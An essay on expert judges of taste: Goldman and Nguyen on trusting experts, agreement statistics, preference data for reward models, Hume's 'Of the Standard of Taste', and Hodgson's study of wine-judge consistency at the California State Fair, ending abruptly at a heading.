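# Expert judges of taste: Hume's ideal critic, blind-tasting evidence and AI training on expert preferences

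## Judging quality when nothing outside the judges settles it

An expert judge of taste is someone whose opinion on how good something is (a wine, a novel, a violin, a page layout) counts for more than most people's. Such judges award the medals at wine competitions and choose the winners of literary prizes. AI developers now hire some of them too, since a record of which of two paragraphs a professional writer prefers can help train a language model. The theory behind the practice goes back to David Hume, who proposed in 1757 that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics with certain qualities. Experimenters have since tested working critics, mostly with wine.

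A critic's judgments are harder to check than a weather forecaster's. If a forecaster often gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, anyone can count over a few years how many of those days were wet and see whether the share is close to 70 per cent. No later event shows whether a critic was right to give a wine 94 points rather than 88. The wine may sell out, win a medal or be praised by other critics, but those are further opinions, some of them formed after reading the first critic's review.

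This affects how critics learn as well as how other people check them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, argue that people develop expertise from experience only if they get immediate and accurate feedback, and that experience can provide such feedback only when the task is predictable. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, though from rival schools, agreed on much the same conditions in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009): a predictable environment and a chance to learn its regularities. Critics do get feedback from editors, colleagues and readers, but they learn from it how to match those people's judgements, which may or may not amount to recognising quality.

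### The novice and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman described the general problem in *Experts* (2001). A novice hears two apparent experts contradict each other. He has no opinions about the field, or none that he trusts enough to use, and he cannot become an expert before he has to decide. Goldman asks whether the novice can still have good reason to believe one expert over the other, and lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the arguments the two experts give, the agreement of other experts, the two experts' credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records.

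Arguments give a novice limited help, because most of their premises are claims within the field that he can't check. He can notice when one speaker answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman counts that as some sign of superior knowledge, though he warns that a well-coached witness can make the same impression. Credentials reflect the approval of other experts, so they are about as good evidence as agreement among experts.

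Goldman argues that agreement among experts counts only so far as they are at least partly independent of one another, and he uses probabilities to show why. Suppose an expert endorses claims of a certain sort 80 per cent of the time when they are true and 20 per cent of the time when they are false. Her endorsement then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by four (80 divided by 20). If a second, equally good expert examines the matter separately and agrees, the odds are multiplied by four again, or by sixteen in total. But if the second person is a disciple who believes whatever the first expert believes, he would agree with her whether the claim was true or false, so his agreement doesn't change the odds. A disciple who copies her only 40 per cent of the time also adds nothing, provided he is as likely to copy her mistakes as her successes, and neither would a hundred such disciples.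 Agreement among ten wine judges who learned from the same teacher may therefore be closer in weight to one judge's opinion than to ten independent opinions.

Conflicts of interest are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out about a critic, and a critic paid by a vineyard deserves less trust than one who isn't. Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through a whole field, because the colleagues a novice might consult for a second opinion share it.

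That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice can check them because some claims he can't judge when they are made become plain to him later. In 2000, only someone with astronomical knowledge could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. A person who keeps getting such claims right must have some way of knowing that others lack, and the novice can conclude this without understanding the method. Similarly, a car owner who has no idea why his car won't start can tell whether it starts after the mechanic has finished.

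Verdicts of quality never go through that change. "This is the best novel of the year" will be no easier for an outsider to check in ten years than it is now. Readers a century on may agree about it, but their verdict will still be an opinion, and it will come too late for anyone choosing between two critics today. Goldman's account is also awkward to apply here. He considered only experts in matters of knowledge and set aside people with unusual skills, such as violinists and textile designers. He also defines an expert partly by how many true beliefs the person holds in the field, but part of the dispute here is whether there are truths about which of two novels is better.

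Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, applies the problem to the arts. His "cognitive islands" are fields in which it takes an expert to recognise an expert. To qualify, a field must have no test whose result an outsider can read, and no link to another field that has such a test. Particle physics fails the second condition. An outsider can't judge the physics, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and an outsider can tell whether a reactor works. Nguyen can't find a comparable field that depends on the judgments of a jazz critic. He presents aesthetics only as a likely island.

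He doesn't conclude that critics are useless, because somebody with a little taste can recognise somebody with more. If a friend repeatedly points out details in paintings that one had missed, and one sees that they matter, one has reason to trust her eye above one's own. But this depends on the taste one started with. People with poor taste will be impressed by what poor critics point out, and will trust them. People whose tastes differ will also rank the same critics differently, so they can't agree on a neutral credential. An organiser who picks judges for a competition, or a company that picks writers to rate a model's prose, has therefore already favoured some tastes over others to some degree.

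Outsiders can check some of the claims critics make. If a taster names a wine's grape or vintage, for example, they can compare his answer with the label. This tests his perception, and a taster who fails badly is less credible as a judge. But passing shows only that he can tell wines apart, not that he ranks them well.

### Reliability, consensus and validity

When there is no outside answer to check verdicts against, experimenters assess the verdicts themselves. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, distinguish gold standards, such as agreement with the facts, from "silver standards", which are used when no gold standard is available. The silver standards are consistency (judging similar cases similarly) and discrimination (judging different cases differently).

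An invented example shows what such standards can and can't be used to detect. Two judges, Ann and Ben, score three short stories out of ten. A month later they score the same stories again, retyped and mixed in with others so that neither judge recognises them. An item repeated without the judge's knowledge is called a replicate. Suppose also that we know the true quality of each story, which nobody could in real life.

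| Story | True quality | Ann, first time | Ann, second time | Ben, first time | Ben, second time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | 9 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| B (medium) | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| C (long) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 9 |

Reliability is how closely a judge's repeated verdicts on the same item agree. Ben's is perfect, and Ann's is decent, since she wavers by a point or two but keeps the stories in the same order. Consensus is how closely different judges' independent verdicts on the same items agree, and here there is none, since Ann's favourite is Ben's least favourite. Validity is whether a verdict tracks the quality it claims to measure. Ann's verdicts roughly do, but Ben ranks the stories in exactly the reverse order of quality because he is scoring length. Length is a cue here, meaning information other than the quality in question that affects the verdict.

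People who study real critics don't have the column of true quality, and without it Ben looks like the better judge. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) uses an index designed for cases with no correct answer to compare with, such as a film review or a student's grade. The index divides discrimination (how much a judge's scores vary between items) by inconsistency (how much they vary when the same item returns). Ann's ratio is 12.5, while Ben's is infinite because his inconsistency is zero. Weiss and colleagues say that a high ratio is necessary for good judgment but does not guarantee it, as Ben's case shows.

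Adding judges does not remove the difficulty. If a third judge, Cleo, also scores by length, she and Ben agree perfectly, and the organisers drop Ann next year as the outlier. Weiss and colleagues raise the same objection to treating consensus as a substitute for correctness, since people may agree on poor answers. For example, if people had to multiply 48 by 53 under time pressure, many might round both numbers to 50 and answer 2,500 instead of 2,544. They would agree with one another and give the same wrong answer next week.

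Ann's errors are noise, variation with no consistent direction, so if she scored each story twenty times, her average score for it would become stable. Ben and Cleo share a bias that pushes most of the panel the same way, so averaging the panel's scores only reproduces it more exactly. Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, makes this distinction for wine and points out that both kinds of error can remain in blind judging, in which the taster does not know the price or the label.

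It is also possible that nobody in the table has made a mistake. Perhaps Ann likes spare stories, Ben likes expansive ones, and the stories never had the single true quality that the table lists. Stable, opposed preferences like these are split tastes. You can't tell split tastes from noise by low consensus alone. Replicates help, because judges with split tastes repeat their own ratings while disagreeing with each other, and noisy judges disagree with themselves as well. But replicates can't show whether Ben's taste is bad or just different from Ann's.

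### Two ways to put a number on agreement

A correlation coefficient measures how far two lists of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (whenever one goes up the other goes down, in exact proportion) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (they move together in exact proportion). Ann's two rounds show how it works. Her average is 6 both times. The first time, her scores stood 2 above, 1 above and 3 below that average; the second time, 3 above, 1 below and 2 below. Multiply the pairs and add them up: 6, minus 1, plus 6, makes 11. The largest total that two lists with this much spread could reach is 14. Eleven divided by 14 is 0.79, which is Ann's correlation with herself. (Three stories are far too few for a real study.)

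Researchers use correlation to measure both reliability, between a judge's first and second scores, and consensus, between one judge's scores and another's. As Weiss and colleagues mention, correlation ignores a constant gap between two sets of scores, and it also ignores a stretched or squeezed scale. A judge who marked every story exactly three points too low would therefore still correlate perfectly with the correct scores. This does no harm when judges only need to rank the stories, but it matters a good deal when a gold medal requires 90 points.

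Many verdicts are categories, such as accept or reject, rather than scores. The obvious measure of agreement is then the percentage of cases on which two judges give the same verdict, but when one category is common, this percentage can be high by chance. Suppose two editors read the same 100 stories, each accepts 80, and they give the same verdict on 84. If each had accepted 80 stories at random, both would accept a given story 64 per cent of the time (0.8 times 0.8) and both would reject it 4 per cent of the time (0.2 times 0.2), so they would agree on about 68 stories. The editors agreed on 16 more stories than that, out of a possible 32. Cohen's kappa, a widely used chance-corrected score, is that fraction, 0.5. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance would give. Like the correlation between two judges, kappa measures consensus and does not show whether the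 verdicts are valid.

### Preference data and reward models

AI developers who want a language model to write well have no instrument that measures good writing, so they collect preference data, records of which of two or more outputs a rater chose. A rater might read a request for a short story set in a hospital, along with two stories a model has written, and pick one. The developers use thousands of these picks to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any story a numerical score. They adjust it until the stories raters picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected, commonly using the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the gap between two scores into the probability that one story is chosen over the other. The first model then writes new stories, the reward model scores them, and further training shifts the first model towards writing that scores high. Developers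 can often check a computer program by running it or a sum by recalculating it, but for the hospital story they usually have only the raters' picks. They therefore test the reward model on picks too, by holding some pairs out of training and counting how often it gives the chosen story the higher score. If a rater always picked the longer story, a reward model that had learned only to favour length would get every test pair right, as long as the same rater had judged those pairs.

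## Hume's account of the true judges of taste

David Hume, the Scottish philosopher and historian, wanted to show that some people have better taste than others without claiming that beauty is a property of books and paintings in the way that weight is. He had hoped to finish his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) with a treatment of criticism, but the *Treatise* failed with the public and, according to *Hume's Aesthetics* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never wrote that part. He published a short essay on taste in 1757, and philosophers still disagree about what it proposes.

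Hume begins *Of the Standard of Taste* by arguing that people disagree about taste more than they seem to. Everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing and condemns affectation, but only because those words already carry praise or blame. When critics discuss a particular poem, they turn out to mean different things by "elegance", so two critics who accept the same list of literary virtues may agree about very little.

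### Two opposed pieces of common sense

According to one familiar view, taste can't be wrong. If a thousand people hold different opinions about the height of a hill, at most one of them is right, because opinions refer to something outside themselves. A sentiment, Hume's word for a feeling, refers to nothing beyond itself, so a thousand readers can have different feelings about a poem without any of them being mistaken. On this view, beauty exists only in the mind of the person who perceives it, and asking for the real beauty of a thing is like asking for the real sweetness of a dish that tastes sweet to one person and bitter to another.

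But people also find some comparisons absurd. Hume says that calling John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet and translator, the equal of Milton is as foolish as thinking a molehill is as high as Tenerife. He says the same of ranking John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison. That example has aged badly, since *The Pilgrim's Progress* is now a classic and few people read Addison for pleasure. Hume adds that people treat tastes as equal when two works are close in merit, but not when the gap is wide.

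Hume keeps both views by separating the feeling from the condition of the person who has it. A feeling can't be false, but someone may be in a poor state to have it, as when a man with a fever doesn't trust his own palate. Hume compares beauty with colour, which he accepts may exist only in the senses. People still treat the colour a healthy eye sees in daylight as a thing's true colour. In the same way, a work's beauty depends on what it makes people feel when their faculties are sound and nothing interferes. This gives a single standard only if people in this condition feel much the same. Hume thinks they do, because the structure of the human mind makes some qualities pleasing and others not.

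Hume's evidence is that some works last. Homer, he notes, pleased readers in Athens and Rome two thousand years ago and still pleases readers in Paris and London. Prejudice or an author's standing can keep a bad poet in fashion for a time, but foreigners and later generations have no such reason to admire him. Commentators call this the test of time, though Hume doesn't use the phrase. Critics can generalise from what has pleased everywhere, and Hume calls these generalisations the rules of art.

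Hume bases the rules of art on experience, so experience can also overturn them. The Italian poet Ariosto mixes comic and serious styles and keeps interrupting his own stories. Hume thinks readers enjoy him despite these habits, because he writes clearly and inventively. If readers turned out to enjoy the interruptions themselves, Hume says, the interruptions would not be faults and the rule against them would be mistaken.

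### The key in the hogshead

Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* to explain what makes one person's taste better than another's. Sancho Panza boasts that judgment in wine runs in his family. Two of his kinsmen once gave their opinion of a large cask of wine that had a high reputation. Both men called it good, but one noticed a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laughed at both. When somebody emptied the cask, there was an old key at the bottom, tied to a leather thong.

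Hume says that producing a rule of art in criticism is like finding the key. Suppose a critic can't see anything wrong with a passage. His opponent first states a principle that he accepts. She then gives examples in which the quality in question is strong and stands alone, so he feels its effect for himself. Finally, she shows him that the disputed passage has the same quality, in a smaller amount or mixed with others. Since he felt the quality in the examples, he has to conclude that missing it in the passage was his own fault.

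Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, imagines two visitors to the National Gallery arguing over two paintings by Caravaggio. One points out that in *The Supper at Emmaus* the disciple's receding hand is much too large. Her companion had not noticed this, and concedes. If this happens all afternoon, he has good reason to think that she sees more than he does. Windsor adds that Hume claims too much when he says that the loser of such an argument "must" give in, because a rule gives only a reason that other considerations can outweigh. For example, a hand out of proportion may be a blemish in an Italian baroque painting but not in a cubist one.

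The comparison between a rule and a key has other weaknesses. MacLachlan (1986), in *Hume and the Standard of Taste*, points out that a rule, unlike a key, has to be accepted, and it isn't clear by whom. He also notes that the key vindicated a minority, the kinsmen, against everyone else, whereas Hume's critic uses the general judgment of mankind to correct someone who departs from it. The laughter at the tasters is Hume's addition and does not appear in Cervantes's original.

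Hume also changed the verdicts. Shelley (1994) observes in *Hume's Double Standard of Taste* that in Cervantes the kinsmen merely report the flavours they notice. In Hume's version, each says the wine would be good except for one flavour, so each is only half right. An organiser who scored that tasting by consensus would have rated the kinsmen badly, since they disagreed with the crowd and with each other.

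The key confirms that the wine contained traces of leather and iron, but not that these made it worse. Windsor likewise points out that the story doesn't connect detecting an ingredient with judging quality, and that Hume needs the rules of art to connect them.

### The five qualities

Hume calls the ability in the story delicacy. People have it when their senses are fine enough to miss nothing and exact enough to pick out every ingredient. Hume says a mixture of small ingredients tests a palate better than strong flavours do. Delicacy in the arts also requires imagination and feeling. Windsor stresses that many of the "ingredients" of a poem exist only for a reader who puts them together in imagination. The critic must also feel pleasure or displeasure at what he finds, so a proofreader who caught every repeated word in a novel but was indifferent to them would not have delicate taste in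 Hume's sense.

Hume thinks practice improves delicacy. A newcomer to any kind of art has a confused feeling about it and can only say whether he likes the whole. With experience he begins to see what each part contributes and how much it matters. Hume applies this to single works as well. He says a critic should go through an important piece more than once, because the first reading comes with a "flutter or hurry of thought" and because some showy writing pleases at first but soon grows tiresome.

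Knowing the admired works of several ages and nations lets a critic judge how good a particular work is. Even the crudest painting has some bright colour and some likeness to its subject, so a person who has seen nothing better may admire it greatly. Hume's example is "a peasant or Indian", which suggests he didn't expect to find his judges in either group. Practice and comparison are procedures for improving taste, as Windsor notes, and a person could go through both and still lack delicacy.

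For Hume, freedom from prejudice means considering nothing but the work. The critic sets aside his friendship or rivalry with the author and, as far as he can, his own circumstances. He must still keep in mind where the work came from. An orator addresses an audience with particular interests and opinions, and a critic from another country or century has to put himself in their place before he can judge the speech. By Hume's standard, a reader who condemns an ancient play for not following modern manners is prejudiced, even if he has never heard of the author.

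The last quality is good sense, or strong sense. Hume doesn't count reason as part of taste, which is a matter of feeling, but he thinks taste can't work well without it. Good sense keeps prejudice in check. Readers also need it to hold the parts of a long work in mind and see whether they fit together, and to judge whether the work achieves its purpose, which for a speech is to persuade, for a history to instruct and for a poem to please. Characters in a tragedy must reason and act as people of their character and situation would, and a critic without good sense won't notice when they don't.

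Most people lack at least one of these qualities, so Hume expects true judges to be rare even in the most cultivated periods. He defines the standard of taste as the "joint verdict" of these judges, "wherever they are to be found".

### The disagreements Hume accepts

Hume allows that even good judges will sometimes disagree without either being at fault, and he gives two causes. The first is temperament. A man may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty. One reader cares most about correctness, while another forgives twenty faults for one moving line. Readers also differ in whether they prefer concise or rich prose. Hume says people choose a favourite author much as they choose a friend, and it is pointless to argue them out of it. But he thinks a critic is wrong to approve of only one kind of writing and condemn the rest.

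The second cause is the customs of an age and country. Readers respond more easily to characters who live as they do, and they need some effort to enjoy an epic in which princesses fetch water from the spring. An educated reader can make allowances for unfamiliar customs, but Hume doubts that an ordinary theatre audience can.

Both kinds of difference would appear in an experiment as disagreement about taste. Hume thinks they affect how much people praise a work more than whether they praise it at all. He makes no such allowance for moral differences. If a poet describes cruelty without disapproval, Hume considers that a real defect in the poem, and he says he can't and shouldn't enter into such feelings. For this reason, he criticizes the lack of humanity in some of Homer's heroes. So his critic must adopt a foreign audience's viewpoint on dress, manners and even most religious beliefs,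 but not on right and wrong.

### Finding the judges

After describing the true judge, Hume asks how anyone could tell one from a pretender. He admits that the question is embarrassing and seems to bring back the uncertainty he started with. He answers that whether a person has good sense, a delicate imagination and freedom from prejudice is a question of fact, not sentiment. People may argue about a given critic for a long time, but they do so by producing evidence, as they would over any other fact. He thinks they will all agree that such a character is worth having.

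Hume claims that the job is easier in practice than it sounds. Aristotle's philosophy gave way to Descartes's, which may give way to another, while Virgil and Terence keep their readers. True judges also stand out in company by their sound understanding. Other people have only a faint sense of beauty on their own, but they can enjoy a fine stroke once someone points it out, and each convert makes more converts. Hume is much more hopeful here than Nguyen, who thinks people with poor taste will trust poor critics. Hume grants that prejudice may win for a time, but thinks it never unites people behind a rival to a true genius for long.

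The passage is optimistic, and Hume asserts much of it without argument. As a more modest fallback, he says it is enough for his purpose if he has shown that tastes are not all on an equal footing.

### The charge of circularity

Hume's critics have long accused him of arguing in a circle. Kivy (1967), in *Hume's standard of taste*, set out the charge in three steps: good works are those that good critics approve of, good critics are those with the five qualities, and we know that critics have the five qualities because they approve of good works. If that is all Hume offers, nobody could use his account to find out who has good taste.

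Kivy thought the charge only partly fair. People also show good sense and freedom from prejudice outside the arts, so an observer can look for these traits in how someone reasons or treats an opponent. Whether a fair-minded juror is also a fair-minded reader of novels is an empirical question. For delicacy, Kivy turned to an earlier essay in which Hume links delicate taste to generally sensitive passions, on the evidence that women have more of both. Windsor doubts that this helps, because Hume recommended cultivating taste as a remedy for people whose passions are too sensitive, and they wouldn't need the remedy if sensitive passions already came with delicate taste.

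Practice and comparison did seem circular to Kivy, because Hume speaks of studying "beauty" and comparing degrees of "excellence", and we must know what is excellent to tell whether a critic has done that. Windsor replies that Hume used these words for artistic merit in general, high or low. A critic who had seen only masterpieces would not know how harshly to judge a bad painting. If practice and comparison require only that a critic has studied enough works of enough different kinds, an outsider can check this by counting the works and the kinds.

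The remaining trait is delicacy, where Windsor thinks the charge of circularity is most dangerous. He replies that Hume can identify good art without relying on the judges. Critics draw the rules of art from works that have passed the test of time. The rules make it possible to identify people who notice small beauties and blemishes that others miss, and those people can then judge newer works. Each step relies only on earlier ones, so the account isn't circular.

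This seems to me to be too quick if it is meant as a defence of the evidence as well as the logic.

 

Caravaggio was out of favour from the middle of the seventeenth century until the early twentieth, and historians usually credit his return to one critic, Roberto Longhi. Windsor raises this case himself and answers that Hume needs only durable and general approval, whoever started it. That is enough to avoid the circle, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. If later admirers like a painter because a critic taught them to, their numbers add little to the critic's own opinion, as Goldman's point about disciples implies. Hume's account of converts making converts describes this kind of dependence. Homer's case is stronger, because his admirers lived in societies that differed in religion, language and government, though they too inherited a tradition of admiring him.

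Kivy also accused Hume of an infinite regress. If Smith likes a poem and Jones doesn't, Smith may cite a critic who praised it, and Jones may reply that the critic lacks good sense. But "good sense" is itself a term of praise, so they have moved their disagreement about value from the poem to the critic. Windsor answers that people can measure good sense against matters of fact. He sees a harder problem behind the objection, that of explaining why these five qualities, and not others, make someone a good judge of art. Hume relies on everyone agreeing that they do, but there are plausible exceptions. Some dance music may be best appreciated drunk, and the art critic Clement Greenberg was famous for judging paintings without studying them first. Windsor suggests that Hume's defenders should give up the idea of one universal taste and accept many "worlds" of art, each with its own shared feelings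 and its own kind of good critic.

### Rules or judges

Hume seems to offer two standards, the rules of art and the joint verdict of the judges. He first defines a standard of taste as a rule that would reconcile people's sentiments, or "at least, a decision" that confirms one and condemns another. Shelley interprets the whole essay in light of this wording. A rule is more powerful than a verdict because once critics establish that some quality pleases, they can settle every dispute about works that have it, not just the current one. But Hume never states a full set of rules, though he describes the judges in detail. In Shelley's summary, Hume prefers the rules but has more confidence in the judges.

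Windsor reverses this, arguing that people can recognise delicate judges only by means of the rules, so Hume can't be more confident of the judges than of the rules. Hume still needs judges because each rule covers only part of a work. You can know that a hand is too large without knowing much about how good the painting is, but a judge can weigh that fault against everything else in it.

The two also help explain why Hume asks for a *joint* verdict. Shelley argues that a true judge, as Hume defines one, is never wrong, so the extra judges serve to separate bad taste from blameless difference, not to correct mistakes. Suppose Alice admires a poem, Bob doesn't, and a true judge sides with Alice. Bob can say that the judge merely shares her temperament. His explanation becomes harder to maintain as more true judges agree with her, but a single dissenting true judge would vindicate him. To rule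 out his explanation completely, Alice would need the agreement of every true judge, including those not yet born.

This leads Shelley to a dilemma. If true judges are real people, they make mistakes and often disagree, so their verdict can't be a perfect standard. If they are ideal, nobody can ask them anything. The text favours real people, I think it is fair to say, since

Hume calls true judges rare rather than imaginary, says they stand out in society, and treats finding them as a question of fact. If they are real people, they can err. A joint verdict then has a second use, which Shelley's reading leaves out, because several independent judges are less likely than one to be wrong by accident.

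*The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) offers another reading, in which the joint verdict is the standard because it includes the judges' blameless differences, not because they agree. A joint verdict on Ovid and Tacitus might then be that both are excellent and that some readers will rightly prefer one and some the other. This reading fits Hume's remarks about temperament, but it is harder to reconcile with his demand for a decision that condemns one of two sentiments, unless the judges at least agree on which works to exclude.

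### Why anyone else should care

Even if true judges exist and agree, a reader who enjoys popular ballads can still ask why he should care what those judges enjoy. In a 2002 paper, the philosopher Jerrold Levinson called this the real problem with Hume's standard. He describes true judges as people who can fully appreciate an art's masterworks. Windsor reports that, for Levinson, these judges are valuable because they guide others to more fulfilling experiences. *A Psychological Interpretation of Hume's Standard of Taste* follows Levinson and treats the standard as a prediction of which works will give people the most pleasure.

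Hume's essay gives the ballad reader some reasons to hesitate. He says that inferior work gives pain to a person used to the best, so a reader who trains his taste will stop enjoying the ballads. He concedes that a very delicate palate can be a nuisance to its owner and his friends, but insists that delicate taste in the arts is always desirable because it is the source of the finest pleasures. A reader who has not had those pleasures has to take this on trust. And if differences in taste due to age and temperament are blameless, a judge of fifty who loves Tacitus is a poor guide to what a reader of twenty will enjoy. A judge's advice is most useful to people who resemble the judge or are willing to practice.

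### Turning the qualities into tests

If it is a question of fact whether someone has the five qualities, an experiment should be able to show that he doesn't. Delicacy is the easiest to test, because the story of the kinsmen is already close to an experiment. But it has no clean cask for comparison, so a taster who complains of an odd flavour in every wine would also be right about the one with the key in it. A better design would give him three glasses, two from the same cask and one with a trace of iron added, and ask which is the odd one out. A guesser is right a third of the time, and gets eight or more right out of twelve less than 2 per cent of the time. The experimenter can then reduce the iron until the taster fails. Even a renowned taster does not have a delicate palate for iron if he does no better than guessing at a level others can detect.

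Passing the test would show only half of what Hume means by delicacy, since the judge must also respond to the difference with pleasure or displeasure. Presenting the same item again unannounced, as the California State Fair did with wine, helps to test the other half. Hume says that a practised critic feels the exact degree of approval that each part of a work is fitted to produce. If so, the critic should give the same item much the same score each time. A critic whose scores vary widely lacks that exactness or was not in a fit state to judge.

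If Hume is right about practice, experienced judges should do better than novices. "Better" has to mean something an outsider can score, such as telling samples apart or repeating one's own ratings, because defining it as agreement with other experts would make the account circular again. If years of tasting or editing made no difference to either skill, that would count against Hume's claim that nothing improves delicacy more than practice. To test the effect of comparison, an experimenter could ask beginners to rate a mediocre painting before and after they study a wide range of others. Hume would expect their ratings to fall.

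A tester could check a critic's good sense by moving two sections of a story or an argument so that the ending no longer follows, while leaving every sentence as well written as before. A critic with good sense should prefer the original. A critic who rates both versions equally has been judging the sentences rather than the whole.

An experimenter can test a judge for prejudice by presenting the same work under two different labels. If a famous name or a high price raises the score, the judge is responding to something other than the work. Some labels may properly affect the verdict, though, because Hume wants the critic to know whom a work was for and what it was meant to do. A judge may properly change his opinion of a speech on learning that it was a funeral oration, but not on learning that his friend wrote it. Blind judging removes both kinds of information, so it protects against prejudice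 but may hide something the critic needs.

Hume's joint verdict can be read as a prediction that true judges will agree, with exceptions he states in advance. They should agree when works differ greatly in merit, as he thought Milton's and Ogilby's did, but may differ over works that are nearly equal. When they differ, each judge's preferences should be steady, and the differences should reflect temperament, age or culture. The blameless disagreement he describes doesn't include judges disagreeing widely over works of very unequal merit or changing their minds at random. On the 2024 reading of the joint verdict, low consensus counts against Hume only if the judges can't agree even on what to exclude.

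Hume could hardly refuse the tests of delicacy and prejudice, since he uses the story of the key to show what delicacy is and says that a prejudiced critic loses all authority. He also asks for calm, attention, a suitable time and place, and more than one look at any important work, so he could object to a test that rushed people through dozens of samples. He would accept consensus as a test only among judges who had already passed the others. Disagreement among people who merely have the title of critic or wine judge doesn't refute his account, because he expects most of them to lack some quality that a true judge needs. For the same reason, anyone who claims that AI training on experts' choices puts his standard into practice needs evidence about those experts beyond their profession.

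If Hume's defenders can dismiss every critic who fails a test as not a true judge, no result could count against him. An experimenter therefore has to choose the judges by their delicacy, practice and fairness before seeing their verdicts. If judges chosen this way still disagreed at random about works far apart in merit, Hume would have to give up the claim that sound judges feel alike. If nobody passed the selection, he could keep the claim, but there would be no joint verdict to consult.

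## The same wine poured three times at the California State Fair

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor of oceanography and statistics who owned a winery in northern California, wondered how the same wine could win a gold medal at one competition and fail completely at others. Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards* describes how he persuaded the chief judge of the California State Fair's commercial wine competition to let him study its judges. Different competitions use different judges, whose tastes may differ, so comparing their results can't show whether anybody made a mistake. At the State Fair, Hodgson could test whether a judge who was given the same wine again would give it the same score.

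He ran the test every year from 2005 to 2008 and published the results in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008). Between 65 and 70 judges took part each year, in panels of four. Judges taste wines in flights, which are sets of glasses served together. For the test, the organisers poured four wines three times each within a single flight of 30 glasses. The judges didn't know which glasses matched.

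The three pours of a wine came from one bottle, so a bad cork or a different shipment couldn't explain why a judge scored them differently. They were also in one flight, so a change in his mood from one day to another couldn't explain it either. Judges at the fair score each wine independently, then discuss it with the rest of the panel and may change their scores. Hodgson used only the scores from before the discussion.

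### One judge's twelve glasses

The scores ran from 80 to 100. A score of 80 meant no award, and bronze, silver and gold each covered a band of scores above that. According to *A maximum entropy estimate of uncertainty about a wine rating*, the fair has used six possible awards in some years and ten in others, splitting the medals into grades such as "silver minus" and "silver plus".

Here is how to calculate one judge's reliability from such scores.

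| Wine | First pour | Second pour | Third pour | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 84 | 80 | 82.7 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 80 | 90 | 96 | 88.7 | 65.3 |
| 3 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 88 | 90 | 96 | 91.3 | 17.3 |

The variance measures how widely the three scores for a wine are scattered. For wine 1, two scores are 1.3 above the average and one is 2.7 below. Squaring these distances, adding them up and dividing by two (one less than the number of scores) gives 5.3. The average of the four variances is 22, and its square root, 4.7, is the judge's pooled standard deviation. It is in the same units as the scores and measures roughly how far a single score tends to fall from the judge's average for that wine.

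Most of this judge's inconsistency comes from wine 2, which he rejected the first time, then judged worth a silver, then a gold. Without that wine, his figure would be 2.7. He was consistent about wine 3, which he rejected all three times.

### What Hodgson found

The typical judge had a pooled standard deviation of 3.6 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, two scores from such a judge for the same wine will differ by about four points on average, and the highest and lowest of three scores by about six. The scale spans only 20 points, so differences of this size are often enough to change which medal the wine gets.

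About 10 per cent of the judges kept their scores for the same wine within a single medal band. Another 10 per cent scored at least one wine anywhere from bronze to gold, or over a wider range.

Judges gave a wine exactly the same score all three times in 18 per cent of cases, mostly for wines they had rejected. (Robert Ashton, who later reviewed this research, described these as cases where the wine received the same medal, but Hodgson meant identical scores.) Hodgson concluded that judges are more consistent about what they dislike than about what they like. That may be true, since an obvious fault such as a smell of vinegar is easy to recognise each time. But the scale also makes scores for bad wines more consistent, because it goes no lower than 80. A judge who thinks a wine dreadful the first time and merely dull the second gives it 80 both times, while an equal change of opinion about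 a good wine produces two different scores.

Hodgson also analysed each panel's scores together. A panel of four judges gave 48 scores to the repeated wines. These could differ because everyone scored one wine higher than another, because one judge was more generous than another, or because a judge particularly liked one of the wines. Analysis of variance, a statistical method, tests whether each of these effects is larger than the judges' inconsistency would produce by chance. In 30 of the 65 panels, the wine was the only significant factor.

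Hodgson concluded from this that only about half of the panels gave awards based solely on the quality of the wine. That is a little harsh on the panels that failed, because a judge who marks everything three points low adds a significant "judge" factor even if he gives the same wine the same score every time. It is also too generous to the panels that passed, because a significant "wine" factor shows only that the judges were responding to something in the wine, which could have been sweetness or colour as easily as quality.

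*Wine judges are rather unsteady, study finds* (Lynch, 2009) quotes Hodgson as saying that consumers should have "a healthy skepticism" about the medals. Hodgson's results support this advice more strongly for a medal based on one judge's score than for one awarded by a panel of four, because a panel's average is steadier than its members' individual scores.

### Are some judges steadier than others?

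Judges' consistency in 2005 did not help predict their consistency in 2006. Hodgson had scores from both years for 26 judges, and the correlation between their consistency in the two years was −0.01. An organiser who invited back only the steadiest tenth of the judges would therefore have had little reason to expect steadier judging the next year.

This suggests that many of the best judges in any year were lucky. Twelve glasses are a small sample for measuring a judge's reliability. If every judge at the fair were equally reliable, with a true standard deviation of 3.6 points, chance alone would still spread out their measured figures, and about nine in ten would fall between 2.1 and 5.0. The judge in the table, at 4.7, and a judge at 2.1 could therefore both have the same true reliability as their colleagues.

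Some judges may still be better than others. With only 26 people, a true correlation of nearly 0.4 could easily have produced a result close to zero, and measuring each of them so roughly makes any real differences harder to see. *The latent distribution of a rating observed* (2022) provides some evidence that judges differ. It analysed scores that 72 judges at a commercial competition gave to wines poured three times, and concluded that the judges' ratings do not all follow the same distribution. To find out which judges stay reliable from one year to the next, an organiser would still have to test them on many more than four wines.

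### Other repeat tastings

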